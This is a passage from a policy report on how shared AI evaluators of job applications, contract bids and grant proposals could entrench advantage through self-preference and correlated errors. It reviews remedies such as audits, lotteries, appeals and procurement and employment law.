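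A model that helps the person in greater need would work against cumulative advantage. In the formula above, r would be negative, and each win would slightly reduce the chance of the next. But sharing an article is a favour, whereas a grant agency asks its evaluator to find the best proposal. AlDahoul and colleagues cite other studies in which models acting as peer reviewers favoured famous authors, elite universities and longer publication histories. None of the requesters in their own experiment had a record of past wins, so the experiment does not test r directly.

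Reputation may also matter only when applicants are otherwise equal. Chu and Hou found that models always recommended famous skincare brands over otherwise identical competitors, but that a competitor could remove this preference with a customer rating advantage of less than 0.1 stars. If an evaluator of bids behaved similarly, an incumbent would win every tie but lose to any visibly better bid. Winning ties could still matter a great deal when AI writing makes most bids look alike.

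#### Learning from a few early results

An evaluator could also create an advantage for a whole group. In *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, Yildirim (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago had 15 language models assign candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs. After each choice, the researchers told the models whether the candidate had succeeded. Every candidate was equally likely to succeed in every job.

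The models nevertheless developed stereotypes. After a member of the Tufa group failed as a doctor, for instance, a model tended to avoid other Tufa candidates for that job. People had done the same in an earlier version of the game, but the models did it more. Within a family of models, the newer and more capable ones were more biased, and OpenAI's o3 separated the groups most strictly.

The cause is a lack of exploration: the models keep choosing what has worked and rarely test the alternatives. Suppose every candidate has a 60 percent chance of success, and an evaluator hires one person from each of two groups. In 48 percent of cases, one succeeds and the other fails. If the evaluator then always chooses the group with the higher success rate, it will never hire from the other group again, because that group's rate stays at zero without new hires to raise it.

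Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the best argument against a shared evaluator. They prove that when everyone picks the option with the best record so far, a population that shares all its information is more likely to end up wrong about which option is best than one divided into separate groups. Separate groups have different early luck, so one may keep using an option that another has abandoned. In their hiring simulations, firms with separate information chose better people over 200 rounds than firms that shared one evaluator of the same quality. A shared evaluator that pooled all the separate firms' initial information did better still.

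Most AI evaluators of applications probably do not learn in this way yet. A model that reads each bid afresh has no information about how earlier winners performed. The risk arises if an institution gives the evaluator past results, such as summaries of earlier contracts. If bidders who used one model to write their bids happened to do well in the first few contracts, the evaluator might start to favour that model's style. This is an inference from the experiment, which involved ethnic groups and no writing.

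### What stops an early lead from growing?

Winning work can also make an applicant less likely to win more, because a busy contractor runs out of staff or raises its prices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, tested such limits in a simulated freight market. Language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted for 50 companies that each had a load to send every day for 30 days. Each model ranked three of up to 20 carriers, and the load went to the highest-ranked one with room. Carriers charged more when too many customers wanted them, and they earned customer ratings only by carrying loads.

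On the first day, the models mostly chose the same few carriers. When OpenAI's model was shown all 20 carriers, the three most popular received 79 percent of first choices. Models from all three providers also most often chose the same carrier when shown the same set, so the concentration did not depend on a dominant provider.

Most of that lead had disappeared by the end of the month, when the top three carriers' share had fallen to 42 percent, compared with 18 percent if the models had chosen at random. In one run, the original favourite's share of first choices fell from 74 to 12 percent as its price rose to the maximum. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, the favourite still lost its lead, which suggests that limited capacity was the main reason.

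Newcomers benefited from the overflow. One reliable carrier began with a poor rating of 0.25, based on only four reviews. It carried 81 loads during the month, and its displayed rating rose to 0.84, close to its true reliability of 0.90. Shippers paid for this correction, since average prices rose by about 80 percent.

Some leads lasted, however. Across repeated runs, the top three carriers' final share ranged from about 31 to 69 percent. Replacing customer ratings with the carriers' true reliability made no detectable difference to this range. Most of the variation came from differences between the carriers and loads in each simulated market, so the range does not isolate the effect of early luck.

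The market's rules had more effect than the choice of AI provider. When the models had access to each carrier's remaining capacity, the top three carriers' share fell to 29 percent, from 46 percent in the comparison runs. Splitting the shippers among the three providers' models reduced it to 41 percent, a drop that could have been due to chance.

Jobs have a similar limit on capacity, because someone who accepts a full-time post normally leaves the market. The limit is weaker for contracts, since a successful company can hire more staff. It may be weakest for grants, because a researcher can often hold several at once and use the money to write more proposals. The simulation is therefore most reassuring about jobs and least reassuring about grants. Reliability also had no effect on whether a load arrived in the simulation, whereas a contractor that fails to deliver normally damages its own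 record.

### From one kind of award to another

Part of the full claim about a dominant evaluator is that winning a contract, job or grant helps the winner get the others. Researchers have documented some of these effects, but others are only plausible.

| Earlier result | Later result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | Documented near the funding line in the Netherlands, with similar results in Britain |
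| Grant | Job | Documented for Dutch researchers who became professors |
| Job | Job | Documented indirectly: long unemployment lowers the chance of an interview |
| Contract | Contract | Reputation helps freelancers win small online jobs; inferred for public contracts |
| Contract | Grant | Inferred: a customer can show that a product works |
| Grant | Contract | Inferred: a grant can pay for a product that a city later buys |
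| Job | Grant | Inferred: a university post can provide a laboratory and the right to apply |
| Contract | Job | Inferred: a company with secure income can attract better staff, who can then cite the work |

An evaluator that wrongly rejects someone at several employers could lengthen their unemployment, and later employers may then count the gap against them. The evidence on unemployment comes from earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues cite. They could not observe this effect themselves, because their data contain pymetrics's recommendations but not the employers' final decisions.

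People made the decisions in all the documented transfers, so none of them shows an AI evaluator's bias passing from one award to the next. The record of past awards belongs to the applicant, whichever company's model helped write the application. If the sensor company wins a contract with help from A's writer model, it can switch to a competitor's model the next day and keep the city as a reference. Cumulative advantage can therefore entrench past winners without making it harder for them to leave A.

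An effect that passes from one kind of award to another and back would usually be weak. If winning a contract raised the company's chance of a grant by 10 percentage points, and the grant raised its chance of the next contract by 10 points, the first contract would raise the chance of the next one by only 1 point through the grant. The effect would be larger if each win raised the chance of several kinds of award at once, as the Dutch grant seems to have done by bringing both money and professorships.

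## What can institutions change in the way they evaluate?

An institution that scores applications with AI cannot stop others from choosing the same model, but it can change the instructions and documents it gives the model, the rule that turns scores into decisions, and the checks on rejections. Experiments support some of these changes and simulations support others. The case for appeals and expiry dates rests mostly on reasoning.

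### Changing the instructions or adding a vote

In their CV experiment, Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce self-preference, which belongs to the second link. In the first, they instructed the evaluator to judge only a CV's content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written it. In the second, they took a majority vote between the evaluator and two small Llama models that had shown little or no self-preference. The table shows each evaluator's preference for its own summaries over human ones, as a difference in selection probability adjusted for text features.

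| Evaluator | No change | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Xu and colleagues summarise the relative reduction as 17 to 63 percent, although the vote cut Llama 3.3's preference by 71 percent. A lot of bias remains, since GPT-4o would choose its own summary over an equally good human one about 80 percent of the time with the instruction, and the panel would do so about 65 percent of the time.

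The instruction is free, but it worked far better on Llama than on DeepSeek, so an institution would have to test it on its own evaluator. The vote needs two extra calls to cheap models and may also reduce accuracy. Suppose the two extra judges chose at random. Half the time they would disagree and the large model would decide, and the other half they would agree on a random choice. That would halve GPT-4o's bias from 82 to 41 percent, but if the large model alone picked the better of two CVs 80 percent of the time, the panel would do so only 65 percent of the time. The small Llama models may judge better than chance, but a fall in bias doesn't prove that a panel chooses better candidates.

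Both results come from comparing AI text with human text, so they are evidence that an institution can lower the gate tax, but not that it can stop an evaluator from favouring its own provider's customers over a competitor's.

### Scoring facts before prose

A city could have its evaluator score the sensor company's price, certificates and test results, and record that score before the model reads the written proposal. This weakens the second link because the prose could not influence the first score.

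In a study by Pagan and colleagues, evaluators gave writer models much smaller advantages when they could see the CV. CVs alone also separated the candidates best. Close matches for the job outscored moderate matches by 2.25 points on the CV, 1.89 on the letter and 2.12 on both together. Some of that difference is built in, because the researchers used the CVs to form the two groups. Both groups also scored higher on their letters than on their CVs, with moderate matches averaging 4.16 points on letters and 1.95 on CVs.

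Giving evaluators more facts did not make all of them more neutral. When DeepSeek V3.2 could read the CV, it ranked some writer models above others about 40 percent more consistently.

Giving more weight to facts such as past contracts or publications also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. It weakens the second link but strengthens the fourth, cumulative advantage. The city can limit this effect by asking for facts that a new company can also supply, such as an independent test of its sensor.

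Institutions that score with a checklist can reduce self-preference by choosing their criteria carefully. In tests by Pombal and colleagues on medical advice, criteria that took points away were more vulnerable to self-preference than criteria that added them, and criteria about communication were more vulnerable than those about accuracy. In a test of how well models follow instructions, self-preference fell when the researchers dropped the criteria on which different models often disagreed. A funder that did the same might lose the criteria it cares about most, such as originality, on which judges often disagree.

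### Auditing by writer model

An employer can look for demographic bias by comparing outcomes for different groups after a hiring round. It cannot do this for writer models, because it doesn't know which one each applicant used. Pagan and colleagues therefore propose an audit that creates the comparison in advance. Adapted to a grant agency, it would have four steps:

1. Take a sample of old applications and remove the names.
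2. Have several writer models produce a new version of each application from the same facts. A few versions by people would show whether the evaluator penalises unaided writing.
3. Score every version several times, with the agency's usual instructions.
4. Compare the scores of versions that describe the same project, and count how many crossed the cut-off because of the writer.

With 50 projects, 11 writer models and four repetitions, the agency would need 2,200 evaluations. If each proposal is 20,000 tokens long and each reply is 1,000, scoring would cost about $550 at Fable 5's launch prices, and writing the 550 versions would cost about the same. Staff time would probably cost more.

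An audit weakens the second link only if the agency then changes the evaluator, the instructions or the documents. The result also goes out of date quickly because providers keep updating their models, so Pagan and colleagues recommend repeating the audit regularly. The agency also needs people to rate some of the versions so that it can tell bias from a fair reward for better writing.

Publishing the results could backfire by showing applicants which writer model to buy, and so strengthen the third link. Pagan and colleagues consider this risk modest because the preferences change with each update. They also advise employers to keep writing help separate from screening. A jobs platform that followed this advice would not offer applicants a writing tool built on the model that scores them.

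### Using evaluators from several providers

An institution could keep validated evaluator models from several providers and pick one at random for each round. Applicants could then no longer match the model they write with to the evaluator, which would weaken the third link. The institution would also have a tested replacement if one provider withdrew its model, which would weaken the fifth link.

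No experiment has tested choosing evaluators at random for real applications, but the scores that Pagan and colleagues collected give a rough estimate of the effect. With a random draw from all nine evaluators, an applicant who wrote with DeepSeek V4 Flash would gain 0.10 points on average, instead of the 0.22 points that model gave its own letters. The random draw mostly evens out each model's special preference for its own text, but leaves the approval that the evaluators share.

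The agreement between evaluators on who wrote the best letter indicates how much taste they share. If each evaluator's ranking of the writers combines a common taste with an independent one, the correlation between two evaluators equals the share of the variation that comes from the common taste. That correlation was 0.63 for letters alone and 0.27 with the CV. Choosing an evaluator at random would therefore leave nearly two-thirds of the variation in place for an employer that reads only letters, but about a quarter for one that also reads CVs.

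A funder that picks the scoring model at random has to use the same model for a whole round, because some models mark much more strictly than others. When scoring CVs alone, GPT-4o-mini gave an average of 4.40 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash only 2.42. The funder could instead have every model score every application and average the rankings.

#### Shared errors

Averaging also reduces self-preference. Pombal and colleagues had five models from different families vote on whether a text met each criterion. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Including good judges mattered more than including judges from different families.

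Voting can't correct an error that all the judges make. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models make the same mistakes when judging which of two answers is better. They express the result as the number of independent judges that would provide as much information, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The table shows results for 400 pairs.

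| Panel | Average accuracy of a model | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 leading models and the 5 small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models, though from three different providers, made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all six leading models, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models. Adding small models made the panel more independent than the three leaders but slightly less accurate. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

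Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an even smaller benefit from combining models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one dataset and beat it by 6.5 percentage points on another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

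Neither study used applications, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the same pattern could systematically screen people out of jobs. In their hiring test, Bone and colleagues counted 17.3 percent of candidates as excluded, meaning that at least nine of ten providers' models usually preferred the competitor. If an employer picked one of the ten models at random, such a candidate would have at most a one-in-ten chance of getting a model that did not usually prefer the competitor. Many of these candidates were probably weaker than the competitor, but random selection would do little for those who weren't.

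Using a variety of providers is a better remedy for self-preference than for systemic rejection. Bone and colleagues suggest that firms could train models on their own examples of good decisions, which might make errors less alike, but few cities could afford to do that. It would be cheaper to keep a small set of cases with trusted human judgements, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, and use it to find the mistakes that a panel's members share.

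### Drawing lots near the cut-off

In a partial lottery, an institution accepts the strongest applicants, rejects the weakest and draws lots among the rest. This leaves the evaluator's bias in place but makes it less likely that the same person is rejected everywhere.

Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision, though not usually a moral problem in itself, becomes one when many institutions use the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same data, because a single arbitrary judgement can then exclude someone from a broad range of opportunities. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of research on equally good models that reach different decisions, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) cite the article in support of deliberate randomness as a remedy.

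*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) gives two reasons for lotteries. The first comes from the philosopher John Broome. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, fairness requires giving each an equal chance. It would then be odd if a patient with a slightly weaker claim deserved no chance, so Broome proposes a lottery in which stronger claims get better odds. The second reason is that an evaluator's scores are uncertain estimates, and a strict cut-off treats tiny differences between them as if they were real.

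The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery could let a very weak claim beat a very strong one. Jain and colleagues accept this, so they also propose a partial lottery. In one of their designs, the top applicants get half of the places directly, and a weighted lottery fills the rest from the next-ranked group, which is as large as the total number of places. A grant agency shortlisting 60 proposals would accept the top 30 and draw the other 30 from those ranked 31 to 90.

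In a simulation where a quarter of applicants succeeded, this design lowered the expected quality of the selection by about 2 percent. It reduced systemic rejection by more than 20 percent when there were at least three decision makers. On Swiss data about who would stay unemployed for a year, the loss in quality was 0.8 percent.

Jain and colleagues found a form of randomization that lost less accuracy on the Swiss data. They trained 11 versions of the same model on different samples, accepted everyone whom all 11 selected, and gave the others a chance in proportion to the number of versions that selected them. For one type of model, this reduced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the same amount of randomness near the cut-off. An institution with evaluators from several providers could apply the same rule to their shortlists, although nobody has tested this.

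#### What a lottery would and would not fix

If three funders share an evaluator that ranks a proposal 70th each time, and each funds only the top 60, the researcher loses three times. If each funder instead holds its own lottery among proposals near the cut-off, at roughly even odds, the chance of losing all three is about one in eight. The lotteries don't help a researcher whose proposal the evaluator wrongly ranks 250th, because that proposal never enters the draw.

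A lottery also does little to reduce the effect of self-preference. With an ordinary cut-off, a small bonus from self-preference matters only to a proposal just below 60th place, which goes from no chance of selection to guaranteed selection. With the partial lottery, the bonus can move a proposal into the draw, or from the draw to guaranteed selection. Each move raises the chance of selection by about half as much, but there are two thresholds where the bonus can help, so the average advantage hardly changes.

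A lottery also has a limited effect on cumulative advantage, because the winner still gets the money and the CV entry. But among applicants of similar standing, chance now decides who gets that first win, whereas the evaluator's quirks may have decided it before.

How much useful information a lottery discards depends on how accurate the evaluator is. The best model that Thelwall and colleagues tested on British proposals produced scores that correlated at only 0.26 with reviewers' average scores. If an agency ranked 400 proposals with a model of that quality, those ranked 31 to 60 would be better on average than those ranked 61 to 90 by about 0.09 standard deviations of the reviewers' scores, assuming scores follow a bell curve, so a lottery among them would lose very little information. The usual objection, that lotteries discard useful information, would be stronger with a much more accurate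 evaluator.

Another objection is that people dislike lotteries. Someone who has spent weeks on a proposal may find a draw insulting, and an applicant who loses one learns nothing about how to improve. A city would also struggle to explain to taxpayers why it had drawn lots for a maintenance contract when one bid scored higher. Lotteries therefore seem easier to defend for small grants and interview places than for large contracts.

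### Limits on delegation

An institution can also keep AI out of assessment, as the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of investigator-led research, has done for its reviewers. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026) sets out the rules, which date from March and rest on the principles that reviewers must not delegate the evaluation and must keep proposals confidential.

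A reviewer may not have an AI assess a proposal, summarise it in place of reading it, draft a review for the reviewer to edit, or check whether a finished review has missed anything important. The ban applies even to a model on the reviewer's own computer, so better data protection doesn't lift it. Reviewers may use AI to search for information on a proposal's topic or to polish the language of a review, as long as they don't disclose the proposal.

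If reviewers comply, the ban removes the first two links from this stage of the ERC's decisions, because there is no AI evaluator that could be shared or could favour anyone. But it takes more of reviewers' time, which is already scarce as applications multiply. Its main weakness is that the ERC would find it hard to detect a reviewer who secretly pastes a proposal into a chatbot. If many reviewers used the same popular chatbot this way, they would create a shared evaluator that no one had tested.

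The ERC's rules treat assessment as a human responsibility, whatever an AI can do. UKRI left the question open in September 2026 and is exploring AI-assisted assessment, beginning with its trial on past applications. That trial can show whether AI agrees with earlier decisions, but not whether those decisions were right, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved. To detect self-preference, UKRI would have to add versions of the proposals written by different models, as in an audit.

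Most of UKRI's eight measures reduce the workload without an AI evaluator, and some of them affect the links:

- **Interviews** for higher-risk awards test the applicant's understanding, which a writer model cannot supply. They weaken the second and third links but take a lot of time.
- **Distributed peer review**, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, increases the number of human reviewers along with the number of applications. It fails if those reviewers hand the work to a chatbot.
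- **Demand management** limits how many applications a university may submit. Salmon notes that this moves the work to universities, which may have less experience of selection. If they used AI to choose their candidates, the gatekeeping evaluator would simply move to an earlier stage.
- **Larger and longer awards** mean fewer competitions to assess. As Salmon observes, they also raise the stakes of each application, which could strengthen cumulative advantage.

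None of the eight is a lottery.

### Human review, appeals and expiry dates

*Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (Almeida, 2026) distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it. AI is clearly useful for checking deadlines and finding missing documents, but a person needs to take responsibility for judgements closer to merit. The distinction is only useful if that person can realistically disagree with the AI. An official who sees a low AI score before opening a bid will probably read the bid as weak, so officials should record their own view before seeing the score.

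Institutions can have people review a random sample of rejections to see whether the automated evaluator has a problem. This costs less than reviewing every rejection, which would remove much of the saving from automation. If 5 percent of rejections are wrong, a random sample of 50 will include at least one mistake about 92 percent of the time. The sample protects future applicants more than current ones, because most of the people wrongly rejected in that round will not be in it. The review can also miss a bias that the human reviewers share with the evaluator.

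An appeal can correct an individual mistake before the applicant loses the next job or grant because of it, which weakens the fourth link. Applicants can appeal only if the institution tells them that an AI scored their application and gives a reason. A person also has to review the appeal, because running the same model again would nearly always confirm the first score. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly scored the same material in Pagan and colleagues' tests, its scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 points. Another provider's model would probably agree too. Appeals also have drawbacks, since writer models make them as easy to produce as applications, and confident applicants may appeal more often than those with the best case.

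Institutions and vendors can put expiry dates on stored results, so that a mistaken result stops counting after a set time. The vendor pymetrics reused game results for 330 days. Someone who applied to one of its clients every 30 days could have had a single bad result count in 11 applications. With a 30-day limit, it would count in one or two. Applicants would have to play the games more often, though, and some weak candidates would eventually pass by luck.

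When a language model does the scoring, stored scores should also expire when the provider changes the model, because the old and new scores may not be comparable. The institution can keep expired scores for audits, as long as neither the evaluator nor the officials see them when judging the next application.

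## What can governments and regulators do?

Governments can use procurement, employment, AI and competition law, or they can change how the market for evaluators works. Much of this law is already in force, but legislators wrote almost none of it with AI evaluators in mind. It offers little protection to a job applicant who is rejected because of which AI model wrote the application.

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Link it mainly addresses |
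|---|---|---|
| US federal rules on judging bids | In force, with nothing specific to AI | Second (an edge unrelated to merit) |
| US federal clause for buying AI | In effect since 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow | Second and fifth (the cost of leaving) |
| US federal guidance on lock-in | Applies to contracts since autumn 2025 | Fifth |
| EU AI Act duties for hiring tools | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | Second |
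| US discrimination law | In force; a judge let claims against a vendor proceed in June | Second, for protected groups only |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Second, for sex, race and ethnicity only |
| EU and UK rules for powerful digital firms | In force, with no known use against an AI evaluator | Second and fifth |

### Rules for using AI to judge bids

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for US government purchases. It has no rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, could add one soon because it is already rewriting all of it. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* lists Part 15, which governs the evaluation of negotiated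 bids, among the parts under revision.

Older rules still limit what agencies can do. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) explains that under Part 15, an agency must follow the criteria it gave bidders, document its conclusions and keep records that can support the award if a losing bidder protests. The official who makes the award may use other people's reports but must exercise independent judgment and record the reasons for the decision. The lawsuit over the Army contract may test how these rules apply to AI.

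In *Abdicated Judgment*, the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman describes how an AI evaluator could produce a long record that nobody can defend. In her example, an official in an understaffed office receives a fifty-page report in which the AI has rated every bid, finds no obvious error and adopts it as the agency's decision. A court then asks why the winner's technical strengths justified its higher price. The official can repeat the ratings but cannot explain them, and the vendor's licence may keep the agency from examining the model. With a human team, the official could have questioned the evaluators and asked them to reconsider.

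Tillipman would allow such tools if they give reasons that people can read, follow the published criteria, tie each conclusion to something in the bid, and let officials question or reject the result. These conditions would make plain mistakes easier to catch, but would not expose self-preference. A model that overrates its own prose can still produce a readable reason, such as the clarity of the sensor company's maintenance plan, and cite the right page.

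More generous protest rules have the same limit. In June 2026 the FAR Council proposed changes to protests that bidders file with the purchasing agency itself. Where an independent review is available, the protester would receive a redacted copy of the award decision, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). That would help a bidder show that the agency ignored a criterion, but the bidder would need scores from many bids to show that the evaluator favoured those written by a particular model.

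#### Who should disclose what?

Some agencies already warn bidders that AI may help evaluate their proposals. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a US Special Operations Command solicitation that allows AI to summarise proposals, check compliance and point out strengths and weaknesses, but leaves every final judgment to officials. A rule could also require agencies to name the model. But bidders could then choose a matching model to write their bids, which would strengthen the third link. To avoid this, an agency could name the model only to auditors, or wait until after the award to tell bidders.

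The *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)* (2026), from a laboratory at the US Department of Commerce, suggests that bidders tell agencies which AI tools they used, what each tool contributed and how people checked the result. An agency could disqualify a bid that lacked this statement. The laboratory presents the framework as an idea, not as policy. It is responding to a surge in weak bids. In a 2024 survey, some agencies reported 40 percent more proposals, nearly 90 percent of them non-compliant.

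Such statements would also let agencies compare scores by writer model, which they now lack the data to do. Agencies would have to hide the statements from the evaluator, since a label can change the scores it gives. The comparison would still be rough, because the companies that choose one model may be better companies than those that choose another. Agencies also have no reliable way to check whether a bidder has told the truth.

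All of these rules are federal. The city in the sensor company example would follow state and local purchasing law, and a grant agency would follow its own funding rules.

### Rules for buying AI

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US agencies can use. In autumn 2026 it issued a standard clause for AI purchases as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulation that takes effect without formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent rule, which would involve another public comment period.

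GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. It doesn't apply if the contractor uses AI only internally, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It would therefore cover an evaluator that an agency bought from provider A, but not the model a bidder used to write its bid. The clause doesn't settle whether the agency may let the evaluator rank or reject bids.

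Several of its terms could still help an agency that uses an evaluator:

- The government may test the model for bias and accuracy. An agency could use this right to run an audit by writer model.
- The contractor must report within seven days any material change that increases bias or worsens performance. This would warn an agency that its old cut-off may no longer be valid, although a week is long enough to score an entire round of bids.
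- The government may stop using the model at any time. If it ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25 percent of the order. On a $200,000 order, the agency would have to pay any removal costs above $50,000 itself.

The main objections to GSA's AI clause are that it is vague and burdens suppliers. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had criticised an earlier draft. One complaint was that the draft might exclude open-source AI. GSA softened the final version but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the phrase could mean very different things to different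 people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees some room for officials to pressure a vendor. That risk is more serious for a model that evaluates bids or grant applications than for an ordinary office tool, because a change in the model could decide who receives public money.

In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239 7001* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked GSA to ban some uses of AI outright, such as automated denial of government benefits without human review. A similar ban for bids and grant proposals would outlaw gatekeeping evaluators, which reject submissions without human review. It would also remove most of the savings from AI evaluation for a funder that receives far more proposals than its staff can read.

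#### Guidance against lock-in

Federal guidance on lock-in predates the GSA clause and is more directly relevant to the fifth link. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tells agencies to avoid costly dependence on a single vendor, look for signs of lock-in during product demonstrations, and make sure that the parts they need to run a system stay available for as long as necessary. According to a summary on JD Supra, the memo also recommends contract terms on knowledge transfer, licensing, clear prices, and the portability of data and models.

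One of its rules requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data or results without the agency's explicit consent. This would weaken a possible network effect because, if agencies withhold consent, A's evaluator cannot learn from bids submitted to one agency to improve its evaluations for another.

The memo excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, unless people use them mainly for the AI. This leaves a gap where lock-in may be most likely. An office suite with a built-in tool for scoring bids, for example, might or might not be covered.

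Tillipman argues that GSA's below-market deals with leading AI firms also undermine the memo, because low introductory prices encourage agencies to commit and become locked in. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an October 2026 deal gives agencies 40 percent off their use of Anthropic's Claude models, with no minimum purchase. At Fable 5's launch prices, the discount would save the grant agency only about $40 on its round of 400 proposals. A discount across all of an agency's work could have more influence, because staff would get used to one provider and might choose its model for scoring too.

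### Employment and AI law

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that they are using it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. The new date for uses such as hiring is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

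The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include judging contract bids or research proposals. An AI tool that screened applicants for the sensor company's engineering job would count as high-risk, while one that rejected the company's bid or grant proposal normally would not.

The Act's rules on training data also target bias that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, or leads to already illegal discrimination, and a preference for one company's prose does neither. The Act's separate accuracy requirement may be more useful, because an evaluator that scores the same candidate differently depending on which model did the writing makes a measurable error.

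EU data protection law already gives individuals some protection. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a gatekeeping evaluator. If it does, a rejected job applicant could ask for a person to review the result. The sensor company could not, because the law protects only individuals' data.

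#### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American test of whether a vendor is responsible for its screening software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says that Workday's software blocked more than 100 applications before employers could consider them (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

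In 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In 2025 it let the age claims go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026. Workday had argued that California's civil rights law did not apply, and Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called the argument "odd". None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

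The case is relevant to the first link because it treats the vendor as a possible source of harm across many employers. Most rules assess each employer separately. CMS's *When hiring algorithms think alike* (2026), a law firm's note on the pymetrics study, concludes that such rules are poorly suited to cases where the same tool rejects a candidate everywhere. Each employer could pass its own audit even if all of them rejected that candidate.

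#### City and state laws

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. It doesn't cover age or disability, which are two of Mobley's three grounds.

Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and has required them to tell applicants when they use AI. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Those records could help an applicant prove a case. However, these laws protect groups such as women or older workers, and do not cover applicants who are disadvantaged because of the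 AI model they wrote with.

#### Why discrimination law may miss the problem

An applicant who used a writer model the evaluator doesn't favor could try to show that the evaluator indirectly harmed a protected group. Suppose an evaluator passes 50 percent of applicants who write with A's model and only 30 percent of equally good applicants who don't. If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women use A's model, 42 percent of men and 38 percent of women pass, so the women's rate is about 90 percent of the men's.

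American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that if one group succeeds less than 80 percent as often as another, this may indicate discrimination. This evaluator would easily pass that test for women and men, even though applicants without A's model succeed only 60 percent as often as those with it. Women would succeed less than 80 percent as often as men only if fewer than 18 percent of women used A's model.

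Bidders for public contracts may have a stronger case than job applicants. In the United States, a losing bidder can protest that the agency judged bids on a criterion it never published, and EU procurement law requires public buyers to treat all bidders equally. Neither rule requires the bidder to belong to a protected group. A private American employer may generally reject an applicant for any reason the law doesn't forbid, even an arbitrary one. If the sensor company could prove the bias, it could therefore have a legal claim over its bid even if a rejected engineer had none.

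### Competition law

#### Favouring one's own products

Competition law limits how a dominant company may favour its own products. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above competitors' in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The court considered the circumstances, including Google's dominance in search, and did not treat all self-preferencing as unlawful.

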